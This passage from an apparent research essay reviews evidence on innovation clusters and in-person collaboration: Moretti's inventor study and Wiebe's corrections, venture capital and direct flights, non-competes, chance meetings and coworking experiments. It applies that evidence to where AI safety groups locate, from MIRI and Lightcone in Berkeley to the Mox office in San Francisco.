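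The drop is so large that Moretti's argument has trouble explaining it. With an elasticity of 0.0676, halving a cluster should cut output by about 4.5 percent, less than a quarter of the actual drop. Losing half a cluster quickly may do more damage than working in a small one, or Rochester may have had other problems. Xerox, its other famous technology company, was also in trouble. Moretti also made a looser comparison of whoever was inventing in Rochester each year. It showed a drop of only 6 to 9 percent, and leaving out Xerox's inventors barely changed the result. Losing its biggest employer can also hurt a city in ways unrelated to the exchange of ideas, and a study of one city can't average out those effects.

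### What survives of Moretti's estimate

In July 2026 the journal that had published Moretti's paper printed a critique of it, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*. Wiebe (2026) reran the analysis and found serious errors in both tests Moretti had used to show that the link between cluster size and patents was causal.

Comparing inventors with themselves over time removes permanent differences in talent, but not changes in an inventor's productivity. An employer in San Francisco might hire a young inventor from Tulsa because she is about to do her best work. To check for this, Moretti charted inventors' patents in the five years before and after a move. Wiebe found that Moretti's calculation did not use the change in cluster size caused by the move. After Wiebe corrected this, inventors who moved to much larger clusters did not gain more than inventors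 whose moves barely changed the size of their cluster.

The other test dealt with outside influences, such as city subsidies for biotechnology. These can attract inventors and also buy them better equipment, so the cluster grows and output rises without either causing the other. To get around this, Moretti used companies with laboratories in several cities. When such a company expands elsewhere, it tends to expand locally too, for reasons unconnected with local subsidies. The calculation required the change in each city's numbers from year to year, but Moretti's code had not sorted the data by city, so it subtracted one city's numbers from another's. When Wiebe fixed this, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

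Clusters could still have an effect despite these null results. Wiebe points out that the data may record moves that never happened, which would hide a real gain. For example, Moretti's code deleted "Jr." and "Sr." from names, so a father and son with the same name were counted as one inventor. If they lived in different cities, this inventor would seem to move back and forth.

The correlation remained after Wiebe cleaned the data, with an elasticity of 0.0588, which would make the estimated gain from moving from Boston to the Bay Area about 11 percent instead of 12. None of the ten problems listed in Wiebe's blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, concerns the Rochester test, though that test still has the weaknesses of a single case. The contents page of the American Economic Review (2026) shows no reply from Moretti. Wiebe says that Moretti refereed the comment and made useful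 suggestions.

Moretti had also found that inventors in larger clusters produced better patents, judging by how often later patents cited them. This result depended on how Moretti handled patents with no citations. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Moretti's code added 0.00001 to each count, which made the step from no citations to a few count as much as a 40,000 percent increase for a patent that already had some. Wiebe instead used a method that treats the step from zero citations to one like the step from one to two, and found that citations per patent fell as clusters grew. One possible reason is that big companies, which tend to be in big clusters, file minor patents to use in lawsuits.

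Another correction made clusters look more valuable. Moretti had reported that the elasticity was about the same in clusters of all sizes. Wiebe found a mistake in that calculation too. The corrected elasticity was 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.143 in the largest. With this correction, and with less prolific inventors included, spreading inventors evenly would cut the number of patents by about 22 percent. In a version that gave more weight to highly cited patents, the loss was about 12 percent, close to Moretti's original figure. All these estimates assume that the link is causal, which Wiebe's corrections put in doubt.

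Wiebe found that the least prolific 90 percent of inventors produced slightly fewer patents in larger clusters, with an elasticity of about −0.035. They may lose out to stronger colleagues when they compete for attention or resources. This estimate could also be a mere correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that results about star inventors apply to everyone else, including the newcomers people hope a hub will help.

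Moretti's paper was the main evidence on technology clusters for the housing policy grants of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds much of the AI safety field. Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend the paper. Wiebe advises readers, "don't update too much on this paper."

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses state taxes to isolate how the arrival of top inventors affects the patents of inventors already there. Taxes are useful for this because they can lead an inventor to move from one state to another but have little to do with the quality of research in either state.

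### Investors and direct flights

Venture capitalists often invest close to home. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, covers 22,986 American companies from 1977 to 2006. Each company's lead investor was the one that had backed it longest. About 30 percent of the companies had a lead investor very close by, and half had one within about 200 miles. But about 40 percent had one more than 500 miles away, so distance didn't stop young companies from raising money.

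Bernstein and colleagues tested whether being near an investor helps a company by studying new airline routes that shortened the trip between an investor and a company it already owned part of. The routes made visits easier without changing which company the investor had backed. Simply comparing companies with near and distant investors could mislead, because an investor may cross the country only for an unusually promising company, which would make distance look good for business. New routes shortened the trip for 1,131 pairs of investors and companies, saving an average of 126 minutes per round trip.

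The companies then produced 3.1 percent more patents, with 5.8 percent more citations each. Their chance of going public rose by 1.0 percent, and their chance of either going public or selling for a good price rose by 1.4 percent. Airlines might open routes to cities where business is already booming, so Bernstein and colleagues compared each company and each investor with others in the same city and year. The results also held for routes that opened because of an airline merger or a new hub. Nearly 90 percent of the 306 venture capitalists the researchers surveyed said they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight.

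This is the strongest causal evidence in the research on investors, but the gains are small. Direct flights mattered mainly for lead investors, who advise companies and often sit on their boards. Other investors mostly provide money, and shortening their trips made little difference. This supports the idea that the Bay Area attracts companies more through advice than through money. It also suggests that investors can give some of that advice by flying in, though the study couldn't compare investors who visit monthly with those who work nearby. The database listed only one office for each venture firm, so some investors were closer to their companies than the data showed.

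Distance also affects which companies get investment in the first place, which the flight study was not designed to measure. Earlier research cited by Bernstein and colleagues found that venture capitalists are more likely to sit on the boards of nearby companies, and more likely to invest in a distant region if they already visit a company there.

### Startups that move to Silicon Valley

If Klepper is right about clusters, a startup from elsewhere should gain nothing by moving to the Bay Area. Jorge Guzman, an economist at Columbia, tested this in *Go West Young Firm*, using business registrations from 26 states between 1988 and 2014. A company that moves its headquarters to another state has to register there, so he could trace moves. The study covers 488,960 companies registered under Delaware law but operating across the country. Delaware registration was a simple way to find ambitious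 startups, because venture capitalists usually insist on it and owners of small local businesses seldom pay the extra fees.

Only 0.25 percent of the companies Guzman studied moved to Silicon Valley (the San Francisco and San Jose metropolitan areas) within two years of their founding, yet they made up 2.9 percent of those that went public or were acquired within six years. In a simple comparison, their odds of success were 8.3 times higher, but better companies were more likely to move.

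To allow for this, Guzman trained a machine-learning model on companies that had stayed in their home state. It predicted success from facts available at the founding, such as the company's legal form, its patents and trademarks, and the length of its name. Given one successful and one unsuccessful company, the model identified the successful one 85 percent of the time. Guzman then compared the results of the companies that moved with the model's predictions of how they would have done at home. That halved the apparent benefit of moving to Silicon Valley, to about 4.1 times the odds of success. Moves to other places also seemed to help, at about 2.3 times the odds.

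Guzman found no noticeable benefit for the 40 percent of companies whose prospects had looked weakest at founding. Among the rest, the benefit grew as prospects improved.

Guzman also compared companies that had already moved with companies that would move later. The early movers showed no sign of doing better before they moved. Five or six years afterwards, they had filed about 1.7 more patent applications each and raised $4.6 million more in venture capital, and they were 7.1 percentage points more likely to have gone public or been acquired.

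This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but unmeasured differences between companies could still explain some of the gain. Companies were 2.4 percentage points more likely to go public or be sold in the same half-year as their move, too soon for a new location to have helped. Some probably moved because a Silicon Valley buyer was already interested in them, as Guzman acknowledges. The model also doesn't account for a founder's persuasiveness, or an investor's promise to put in money if the company moves. Guzman calculated that unmeasured differences would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gain, but this assumes that they affect success no more than the measured ones do. A waiting buyer may well have a larger effect.

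Companies that moved to Silicon Valley during the dot-com boom were much more likely to go public or be acquired, but this benefit almost disappeared for those that moved after the crash. The gains in patents, trademarks and revenue varied less between the two periods. So part of what a company gets from Silicon Valley is access to a rising market, which it can lose soon after paying to move.

In the published version of *Go West Young Firm*, Guzman reports that moves to many other regions had no effect, and that companies gained most when they left a weak startup region for a strong one. The amount of patenting in the new location predicted a company's gains better than the amount of venture capital or the number and quality of other startups. This is some evidence that the gains came more from learning than from finance. Within Silicon Valley, companies also did better if they moved to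 postcodes with more promising startups. Neighbourhoods may therefore matter, but the companies chose where to move, and those with the best prospects can usually pay the highest rents.

Guzman suggests that so few founders move because they would give up a lot personally. A founder may prefer to stay near family even if the company would do better elsewhere.

### Job changes and non-compete agreements

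Non-compete agreements usually last a year or two after an employee leaves, and most American states have enforced reasonable ones. California law has voided them since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Employees in California still can't take trade secrets with them, but they can take their skill and general knowledge to a competitor the day after they leave.

Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Stanford and Columbia, argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes explained much of Silicon Valley's advantage over Route 128, since Massachusetts enforced them. Saxenian had credited Silicon Valley's culture, but Gilson thought that culture grew out of the law. Each company wants to keep its own staff and hire everyone else's, so if non-competes were legal, every company would use them and knowledge would spread more slowly. California prevented this by accident,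 with a law that predates the computer industry by decades. The drawback is that companies have less reason to invest in knowledge that employees may soon take to another company.

If Gilson is right, people in Silicon Valley should change jobs more often. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, using a monthly government survey. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California, with a gap of roughly 40 percent of the average rate. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's. This fits Gilson's argument, because the law covers the whole state, while Silicon Valley's culture presumably doesn't extend that far.

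Fallick and colleagues found, though, that outside the computer industry Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. The same law applied to these workers, so the law alone can't be enough to produce frequent job changes. The economists attribute the difference to how companies design computers. Manufacturers agree on how the parts fit together, so many companies can compete to make a better disk drive or chip, and nobody knows in advance who will win. When one company produces the best design, it is worthwhile for engineers to move there quickly. Rebitzer told Virginia Postrel for her column *In Silicon Valley Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation* that in most industries it is easier to design special parts that fit one product.

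Their study measured how often people changed jobs, not whether they took useful knowledge with them, and California differs from other states in many ways besides this law. Michigan provides a cleaner test, because it began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by mistake, when its legislature repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that job changes among Michigan inventors then fell relative to those in states that didn't enforce non-competes. So the law does affect how often people change jobs, at least among inventors.

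AI companies resemble the computer companies in the study, since their researchers use similar methods and nobody knows which approach will work best. Anthropic's founders could leave OpenAI and start a direct rival in the same city. In Britain, Google DeepMind has held some staff to non-competes of up to a year, according to a 2025 report in Business Insider. But job changes only help an organisation that hires people from its neighbours or loses people to them, so a safety charity that moves to San Francisco and never recruits from the AI companies will learn nothing this way.

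### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

People can also learn from neighbours by talking to them, without changing jobs. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, tried to measure this using smartphone location records from 2016 and 2017. They mapped the buildings of 18,360 workplaces that belonged to companies with patents and were within 50 miles of Stanford, an area that includes San Francisco and Oakland. They assumed that a phone's owner worked in one of these buildings if the phone spent at least 20 different hours there in a month, which gave them about 51,500 workers.

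One study counted a meeting whenever phones from two workplaces were in the same place at the same time. Companies whose workers met more cited each other's patents more, even after allowing for the distance between their offices. But people arrange meetings with companies they already want to learn from, so that interest could be causing both the meetings and the citations.

To deal with this, the economists looked at neighbouring companies. Suppose a chip company in Palo Alto and a software company in San Jose each have a neighbour in some unrelated industry. If workers from these neighbours often end up in the same places, perhaps because their commutes pass the same cafés, workers from the chip and software companies probably do too. The neighbours have no professional reason to meet, so their meetings measure how easily the local geography brings people together. Atkin and colleagues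 used only neighbours whose industries never cited or supplied each other, and they ignored meetings within five kilometres of either company's office, in case the companies had chosen their locations to be near particular people.

With this method, they estimated that removing a quarter of the meetings would cut citations between these workplaces by about 8 percent, and that if a quarter of office workers worked from home, meetings would fall by 17 percent and citations by 5.2 percent. Chance meetings seem to account for at least part of the effect. The result was the same whether they used neighbours' meetings during the working day or at other times, and they reasoned that the working day should have mattered more if planned meetings were the cause.

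Unlike Moretti's and Guzman's main estimates, this one concerns movement within the Bay Area, so it is more relevant to the choice between San Francisco and Berkeley. It supports the idea that people on opposite sides of the bay will learn less from each other if they rarely cross paths. But phone locations don't show whether people talked, and they are accurate only to about 20 metres, so two strangers at opposite ends of a restaurant may count as having met. The method also depends on the neighbours having no hidden connection to the companies being studied, which nobody can fully check. Atkin and colleagues warn that the effect may be larger in Silicon Valley than elsewhere, because people there are known for talking to one another.

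The effect is also modest, at eight percent fewer citations for a quarter fewer meetings. If the relationship held for larger changes, which the study can't establish, doubling an organisation's chance meetings might increase citations to and from its neighbours by about a third. Most of the knowledge in patents would still spread in other ways.

### What patents, citations and company sales leave out

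All of these studies depend on outcomes that somebody happened to record. More than 90 percent of the patents in Moretti's data came from inventors at private companies, and patenting varies widely even among companies. Makers of drugs, chemicals and medical equipment applied for patents on more than two-thirds of their innovations, while makers of food, textiles, glass and steel did so for fewer than 15 percent of their new products. AI safety researchers mostly publish papers, software and tests of AI models, and rarely patent anything. Moretti's data also leave out inventors in any year when they have no patents, so a cluster that encouraged people to spend five years on a hard problem could look unproductive.

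Citations are a better guide to a patent's importance, and Bernstein and colleagues cite research showing that one more citation per patent adds about 3 percent to a company's market value. But inventors can only cite work they know about. If an engineer in San Jose cites a neighbour's patent instead of an equally good one from Ohio, the neighbour's patent gains a citation without being a better invention. This may explain some of the extra citations in the phone study.

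A company may be sold because it has done well or to save it from failure. Bernstein and colleagues counted only sales above $25 million because, they note, first-round investors don't recover their money in 38 percent of acquisitions. Measures based on sales or patents also leave out the cost of living in the cluster. For an organisation, a 12 percent gain in patents would not justify a 50 percent rise in rent and salaries.

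These measures also treat faster invention as good in itself. If a lunch conversation with a safety researcher helped an AI company build a more powerful model sooner, studies like these would count that as a gain, though many people in the AI safety community would consider it harmful. If the conversation instead persuaded the company to delay a dangerous release, the records would probably show no effect, or a fall in the company's value.

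## Experiments on people working near each other

People who run shared offices and events decide who sits where and who meets whom. In a few offices, laboratories and conferences, chance or an outside event determined this instead. The results are mainly relevant to how to run a hub.

### How near is near enough

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 startups that rented offices in one of America's largest technology coworking buildings between 2014 and 2017. About a third left each year, and managers gave each empty room to the next startup on a waiting list. The list favoured technology companies and local ones, so the assignment wasn't fully random. But startups close to each other were no more alike than startups far apart, which suggests they hadn't picked their neighbours.

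The researchers tracked the software behind each startup's website, such as tools for recording errors or analysing visitors. A startup was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool that another startup on its floor already used if their offices were within 20 metres on foot, or about two doors apart. Beyond 20 metres, startups on the same floor generally had no more influence on each other than startups on different floors, but the effect reached about 30 metres when the shortest route between two offices went through a shared space such as a kitchen.

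Neighbours mattered most when a startup had many tools to choose from, or was buying a type of tool it had never used. When there were few options, being close made no difference. This makes sense if people ask their neighbours about choices that are hard to make from product websites alone.

Copying a neighbour's software is a minor outcome, though, and the neighbour may not have chosen well. Roche and colleagues also found that startups raised money more often if they had a moderate mix of neighbours and went to the building's Friday lunch. That evidence is weaker because startups chose whether to attend, and sociable founders may be better at raising money anyway.

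Research collaborations take more commitment than software choices. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied them using laboratory moves caused by asbestos removal at the Jussieu university campus in Paris. The French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its link to cancer. Between 1997 and 2014, a separate public body cleared the campus, moving laboratories in five waves, often at short notice and with little regard for where the scientists wanted to go. In the years Catalini studied, the moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248 other pairs.

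Sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to publish together, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points a year. Laboratories on the campus were about 170 metres apart on average, so even a two-minute walk had kept possible collaborators from finding each other. The extra papers began to appear only two years or more after a move. Collaboration hadn't been rising beforehand, so laboratories probably hadn't arranged to be near people they already planned to work with.

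The joint papers were also more likely to be among the most cited quarter of papers in their fields, and there were signs that they were more likely to be among the least cited quarter too. Catalini's explanation is that working close together makes it easier both to try a weak idea and to put a lot of work into a good one.

But the moves didn't increase collaboration between laboratories overall. While a laboratory was away from its original building, the share of its campus work that it did with other laboratories fell by about 2 percentage points. The share with laboratories in its new building rose by 1.6 points, while the share with those elsewhere fell by 3.7. These figures compare whole laboratories over time, so other changes may have contributed. Still, an organiser who counts new collaborations among a hub's members should also ask which old ones they dropped.

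### Whether one meeting is enough

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, tested a much smaller amount of contact. In 2012, scientists at Harvard and its hospitals who wanted a share of an $800,000 fund for medical imaging research had to attend one of three evening events. About 400 people came, and the researchers randomly assigned them to 12 rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, participants took turns presenting posters of their ideas and viewing the others in their room. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so sharing a room mainly added the chance to talk.

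Among pairs who came on the same night, 0.16 percent of those in different rooms applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28 percent of those in the same room, an increase of 75 percent. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have at the different-room rate, so the result depends on roughly eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 112 percent for the increase. That looks too narrow, because their basic estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The standard error they report implies a range from slightly below zero to about 160 percent.

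Neither coming on the same night nor standing at neighbouring posters had a detectable effect. Reviewers did not score applications from same-room pairs any higher, so the meetings may have increased the number of collaborations but not their quality.

The long-term results were weaker. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the publications of 306 of the participants from 2013 to 2018. On average, pairs who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than pairs who hadn't. So one evening can probably help people find a partner for an application due a few weeks later, but there is little evidence that it usually leads to lasting joint work.

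### Similar and different neighbours

Roche and colleagues found that being close helped startups most when they were different from each other. If two startups had different industries and different kinds of customers, being within 20 metres raised the chance of adopting a tool by 3.7 percentage points. If they were alike in either respect, the gain was about 1.4 points. In Paris, laboratories that had written about different subjects gained from sharing a building, while those with similar interests showed no clear gain. Catalini's explanation is that similar laboratories already read the same journals and probably go to the same conferences, so they can hear about each other without sharing a building.

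At the Harvard meetings, by contrast, the whole gain in joint applications at first came from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. But Lane and colleagues estimate that over the next six years, same-area pairs who had talked wrote about one fewer joint paper than they otherwise would have, and cited each other less. The researchers suspect rivalry, since a scientist who learns that someone else has the same idea may prefer to keep their distance.

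Pairs of researchers whose research areas partly overlapped wrote an estimated 1.2 more papers together if they had talked. Lane and colleagues emphasize this result, but the confidence interval (−0.2 to 2.6) includes zero. Only about 300 of the 15,817 pairs had partly overlapping areas, so a few productive partnerships could account for it.

These findings may differ because people had different amounts of time. Two neurologists can write a grant application in a month because they share a vocabulary and know what a good project looks like. A neurologist and an engineer may need a year to find a problem that interests them both, and the laboratories in Paris had several years. If this is right, an organiser running a single evening should introduce people with a lot in common, while someone assigning desks for a year can seat people with less in common together.

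Seating dissimilar startups near each other may not be enough, however. In the coworking building, startups learned most from each other when they were dissimilar, worked close together and went to lunch together. But dissimilar close neighbours were, if anything, less likely than similar ones to arrive at lunch together.

### After people move apart

The Paris moves also separated laboratories that had shared a building. Catalini found no significant fall in how often they published together, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Laboratories in the same building gradually came to cite more of the same literature, but after a separation their interests drifted apart and this overlap shrank.

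Matt Clancy, in the research newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, uses Catalini's study to argue that being close matters a lot for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going. This would favor fellowships and short residencies, because people could make contacts in a few months and then go home to cheaper places. But the separated laboratories in Paris were still on the same campus, a few minutes' walk apart, so the study is weak evidence about a researcher who spends three months in Berkeley and then returns to London.

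### Video calls and remote teams

Melanie Brucks of Columbia Business School and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 602 people and randomly assigned each pair to meet in a room or over video. As *Do zoom meetings kill creativity?* (2022) describes, each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap, and then picked its best idea. The pairs in a room had 14 percent more ideas, according to Daily Sabah's *Pandemic-era videoconferencing impedes creativity, study says*. People on video spent almost twice as long looking at their partner and less time looking around, which may have narrowed their thinking. Brucks recommends turning the camera off while coming up with ideas.

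The two researchers repeated the test with nearly 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company, who had to suggest new products. Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* reports that the pairs in a room again had more creative ideas, but the ideas they submitted were no better than those of the pairs on video. The researchers left out the company's Polish engineers, who had met in a hotel and, according to Medical Xpress (2022), were more interested in the coffee and cookies than in the instructions.

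This experiment was well designed, but it tested a narrow task. Pairs thought of more ideas in person, but they did about equally well at choosing ideas in person and remotely, and companies and research groups carry out only the ideas they choose. The experiment also covered only ideas that people have together. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* argues that working from home could help people have ideas on their own, because they can avoid interruptions and work when they think best. Both could be true, in which case a research group would do well to meet for brainstorming and let people work alone the rest of the time.

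For collaborations that last months or years, the best-known evidence is observational. Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*. They called a paper disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on. When all the authors were in one city, 28 percent of papers were disruptive, compared with 22 percent when the authors were more than 600 kilometres apart.

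Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences in field, period, team size and individual authors, leaving a drop from 20.4 to 19.5 percent. Distance may not have caused even that drop, because the teams were not randomly assigned and people may choose distant partners for projects that extend established work. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average, so remote work looks worse only on some measures of success.

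Lin and colleagues also used author contribution statements from four leading journals to study who did what. Scientists helped conceive the research on 63 percent of the papers they wrote with people in the same city, but the same scientists did so on only 51 percent of the papers they wrote with people elsewhere. Within a city, a famous author and an obscure one were as likely to have conceived the research together as two equally famous ones. In remote teams, that likelihood fell from 33 to 23 percent as the gap in fame widened. This is relevant to hubs that hope to train newcomers, though many of the local pairs were probably students and their supervisors.

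These comparisons are between cities, often hundreds of kilometres apart. A team split between San Francisco and Berkeley would count as remote under the study's definition, but the results don't show whether being split across the bay would harm it.

### A trial for AI safety offices

None of these studies took place in an AI safety office, fellowship or event, and their data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the coworking building, startups learned most from neighbours when they had to choose among many unfamiliar tools, the sort of choice people now ask an AI assistant about. This benefit of being close may therefore have shrunk, though an assistant is less obviously a substitute for finding a good co-author at the next desk.

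AI safety organisers could run their own experiment with little extra work, since they already have to decide who sits where. A partial precedent is *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza et al., 2018), in which a team at the University of Florida matched similar groups of researchers, randomly chose one group from each match, and paid two of its members who hadn't recently worked together to collaborate.

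Suppose a shared office has 100 members in four rooms of 25. Before anyone moves in, members list their research area, their current collaborators and anyone they have to sit with. The organisers assign rooms by lottery, keeping existing teams together and spreading each research area across all four rooms, so that everyone has neighbours from both their own area and others. Repeating the lottery after a year would show whether collaborations survive when people change rooms.

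The main outcome would be whether two people who had never worked together start a joint paper, grant application or project. The organisers should wait at least two years before judging the results, because collaborations in Paris took that long to appear. They should also ask members about collaborations outside the office, in case new partners are only replacing old ones. Outside researchers who don't know the seating plan could rate the quality of the joint work.

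One office might be large enough for such an experiment, depending on how often its members collaborate. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, of which 1,200 would share a room. Suppose that 2 percent of pairs in different rooms start working together, and that sharing a room raises the rate by 75 percent, as it did at Harvard. Then 42 same-room pairs would collaborate, instead of the 24 expected if rooms made no difference. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that big less than once in a hundred trials.

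The pairs aren't independent, because one very sociable person can account for a dozen of them. To deal with this, the organisers could rerun the seating lottery thousands of times on a computer and check how often a simulated seating plan produces a gap as large as the real one. Roche and colleagues ran a similar check with 1,000 random draws, and only two gave an effect larger than their main estimate.

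If members collaborated as rarely as the Harvard scientists did in the weeks after their meeting, the office would produce about two same-room collaborations if sharing a room had no effect and three if it did. That difference would be too small to detect, so several offices or yearly cohorts would have to pool their results.

A fellowship with space in both San Francisco and Berkeley could compare the two cities by accepting people who are willing to work in either and assigning them by lottery. It could then measure, for example, how many fellows in each city go on to work with staff at AI companies. With 30 fellows in each city, the trial would probably detect a difference if the rates were 20 percent in one city and 50 percent in the other, but would usually miss one if they were 20 and 30 percent. Running the same lottery for several years would make it possible to detect smaller differences.

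## Where AI safety groups settled, and what San Francisco organisers report

Founders mostly set up AI safety groups where they already lived, or where they could find donors, colleagues or government officials. Several groups were in the Bay Area before OpenAI and Anthropic existed.

### How Berkeley became the centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped start the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Atlanta in 2000. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and later to Berkeley. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those that achieve the most per dollar, started in New York in 2007 and moved to San Francisco in 2013. People in effective altruism sometimes say that both organisations came to the Bay Area to be near their funders.

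GiveWell is a good example of this. By 2012 it was working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who lived in the region. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which became the largest funder of AI safety work.

The explanation that groups settled near their funders fits MIRI less well. Its first backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, helped found it in Georgia, so its move to California in 2005 took it away from them. Peter Thiel, a San Francisco investor who became its biggest donor for several years, gave his first large sum in 2006. MIRI may have hoped to find a donor like Thiel in California, but it wasn't moving to be near donors it already had.

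The companies that now dominate AI can't have attracted MIRI either, because it arrived ten years before OpenAI started. Other groups then gathered around MIRI. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on clear thinking, opened in Berkeley in 2012. Contributors to the LessWrong website lived all over the world, but the team that ran it ended up in Berkeley too. The university was a separate attraction. Stuart Russell, who had taught computer science there since the 1980s, founded its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

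By the 2020s, people were choosing Berkeley because of the groups already there. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center across the bay in Berkeley. Two years later, its model-testing team became METR, a separate nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. MATS brings new researchers to Berkeley for a few months at a time, and Constellation, a shared research centre, houses many of the groups in one building. Klepper's spinoffs also opened near their parent companies, but Christiano's choice suggests that what mattered to a safety group was being near other safety groups.

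### Oxford, London and Washington

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and much of the early academic work on the dangers of advanced AI came from there. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, also started in Oxford. But Bostrom's institute depended on a single department, the Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. The institute closed in April 2024. Its AI policy group had already left to become an independent nonprofit, GovAI, which now works mainly in London.

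DeepMind has been based in London since 2010. In 2023 safety groups opened a shared office there, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), and the British government set up the body that is now UK AISI. The government would have put its institute in London anyway, but having DeepMind nearby made it easier to recruit experienced researchers. Even so, UK AISI wanted a second office in San Francisco.

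Washington attracts people who want to influence American policy. Georgetown University opened its Center for Security and Emerging Technology there in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies. This work relies on access to officials, which is hard to get from a distance, much as fusion companies rely on national laboratories that are hard to use remotely.

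Some groups have moved to the Bay Area and later left. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that started in Oxford, joined Y Combinator in 2015 and spent a few years in Berkeley before returning to England.

Nobody has a firm headcount for the field, either overall or by city. Adding up the membership lists of shared offices would count some people twice. Mox, for example, gave free drop-in access to staff from 19 partner organisations, including MIRI and Redwood Research, which work in Berkeley. The total would also miss most company staff, including the many researchers at Anthropic.

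### Why Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, opened a shared office in a Berkeley WeWork in August 2021 for people working on AI risk, effective altruism and rationality. Between 500 and 600 people used it, including guests, and more than 100 had more or less permanent access. Three organisations made it their main office, and MATS sent its trainees there.

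In January 2023, Lightcone's leaders announced that the office would close in March. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace published their internal messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka had stopped trusting the community the office served. The office had plenty of users, and neither he nor Pace gave its cost as the main reason for closing it.

Two months earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's most famous donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Habryka saw the scandal as fairly typical of how the movement treated honesty. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably sped up the technology they feared. If so, an office that helped the whole community grow might be doing harm, and he could no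 longer justify the effort.

Some of Habryka's objections concerned Berkeley itself. Many researchers had told him they thought better after getting some distance from its social scene, though he wasn't sure their work showed it. He believed the new offices and money had made people more anxious about who belonged to the inner circle. He had also given in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were a little awkward, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake.

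Pace's reasons were more practical. Lightcone was also developing another site, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in an office to understand how that office was working. An office is hard to experiment with, because people who rely on it for a desk want it to stay the same. Pace saw few new projects come out of the space, except between people who had a long history together. Newcomers increasingly seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job, and he had been admitting people largely for their standing in the movement.

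This is unusually frank evidence, since people who close their own project have little reason to make it look good. But Habryka and Pace were writing just after a scandal, and Habryka himself suspected that part of his gloom came from seeing a familiar social world become more professional. Pace interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, learned of benefits he hadn't known about, and came away more hopeful about building similar places. The office had also been open for only a year and a half, while new collaborations in the Paris laboratories took two years or more to appear in print.

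Money may have mattered more than the messages suggest. Lightcone says in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that its main funders were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, joined in 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm. Austin Chen puts the Future Fund's grants to Lightcone at about $4.2 million, of which Lightcone eventually returned about $1.7 million.

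Lightcone stayed in Berkeley, where it bought a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, with a loan of about $16 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and turned it into a conference venue called Lighthaven. Lighthaven mainly hosts events and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff. When a reader later asked how the venue differed from the offices, a team member replied that Lightcone now charged for most things and that this made people less sycophantic. The team still believed in meeting in person, but had become much choosier about whom it supported.

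### Mox's first year

Mox, a shared office, opened in San Francisco in February 2025. Austin Chen had already listed reasons why it might fail. Shared offices are poor businesses because most of the benefit goes to the tenants. Several similar places, including Lightcone's, had closed or were struggling. Sharing an office might harm people's concentration or make them think alike. And perhaps most of the interesting work in San Francisco happened inside the AI companies, whose staff already had offices.

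Mox grew quickly anyway, from about 40 members on two floors after six weeks to 183 members on four floors a year later. By then it had 15 private offices, and 50 to 80 people came in on a typical day. It had hosted 377 events and five residential programmes. One programme brought 30 fellows to work on AI tools that help people reason, and another trained people to make videos about AI safety. Seldon Lab, which supports AI safety startups, ran two others. Finn Metz of Seldon Lab wrote that Mox had given the programme a foothold in the city, when it might otherwise have defaulted to Berkeley.

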